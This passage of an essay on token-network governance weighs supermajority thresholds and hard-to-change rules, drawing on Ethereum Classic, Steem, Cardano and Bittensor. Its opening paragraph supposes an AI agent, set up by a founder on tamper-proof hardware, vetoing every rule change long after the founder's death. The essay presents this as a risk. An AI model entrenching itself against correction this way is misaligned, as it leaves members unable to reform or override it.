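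No token network comes close to meeting these conditions, but a smaller version would need much less. A founder with 34% of the votes could tell an AI agent to reject every change to a network's rules and leave it running on hardware that nobody can interfere with. If changes required a two-thirds majority, the agent could block reform long after the founder died, even if it wasn't especially intelligent. The other members could fork the network, but only if they could take enough of its computers, weights and users with them.

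### When rigid rules protect members

Rules that are hard to change also restrain people who want to capture a network. This was part of the case for Ethereum Classic. *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". If developers can edit the records to help victims of theft, a government or a rich holder can press them to do it for worse reasons.

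Suppose someone buys 51% of a network's votes. Under simple majority rule, they could immediately award themselves new tokens. If changes need two-thirds of the votes and a month's notice, they have to find another 16%, and the other members have a month to organise or leave. A delay might have helped on Steem, where exchanges used their customers' tokens to replace the witnesses before many customers could object. Cardano's pool operators can similarly use their veto to block other officials who try to entrench themselves.

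A network can make some rules harder to change than others. A limit on how many new tokens anyone can award themselves could be very hard to repeal, while members could adjust the pay formula every year. The effect of a rigid rule also depends on who holds the tokens when the network adopts it. If a founder has 40% when the network starts requiring a two-thirds vote to change its rules, the requirement protects members from a later buyer but lets the founder block every reform. If nobody has more than 5%, at least seven holders have to vote together to block one.

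Waiting for ownership to spread is also risky, because whoever runs the network in the meantime may not want to stop. Bittensor's repeated redesigns show that a token network can stay easy to change for years, but its three keyholders could redesign it because they didn't need anyone else's consent.
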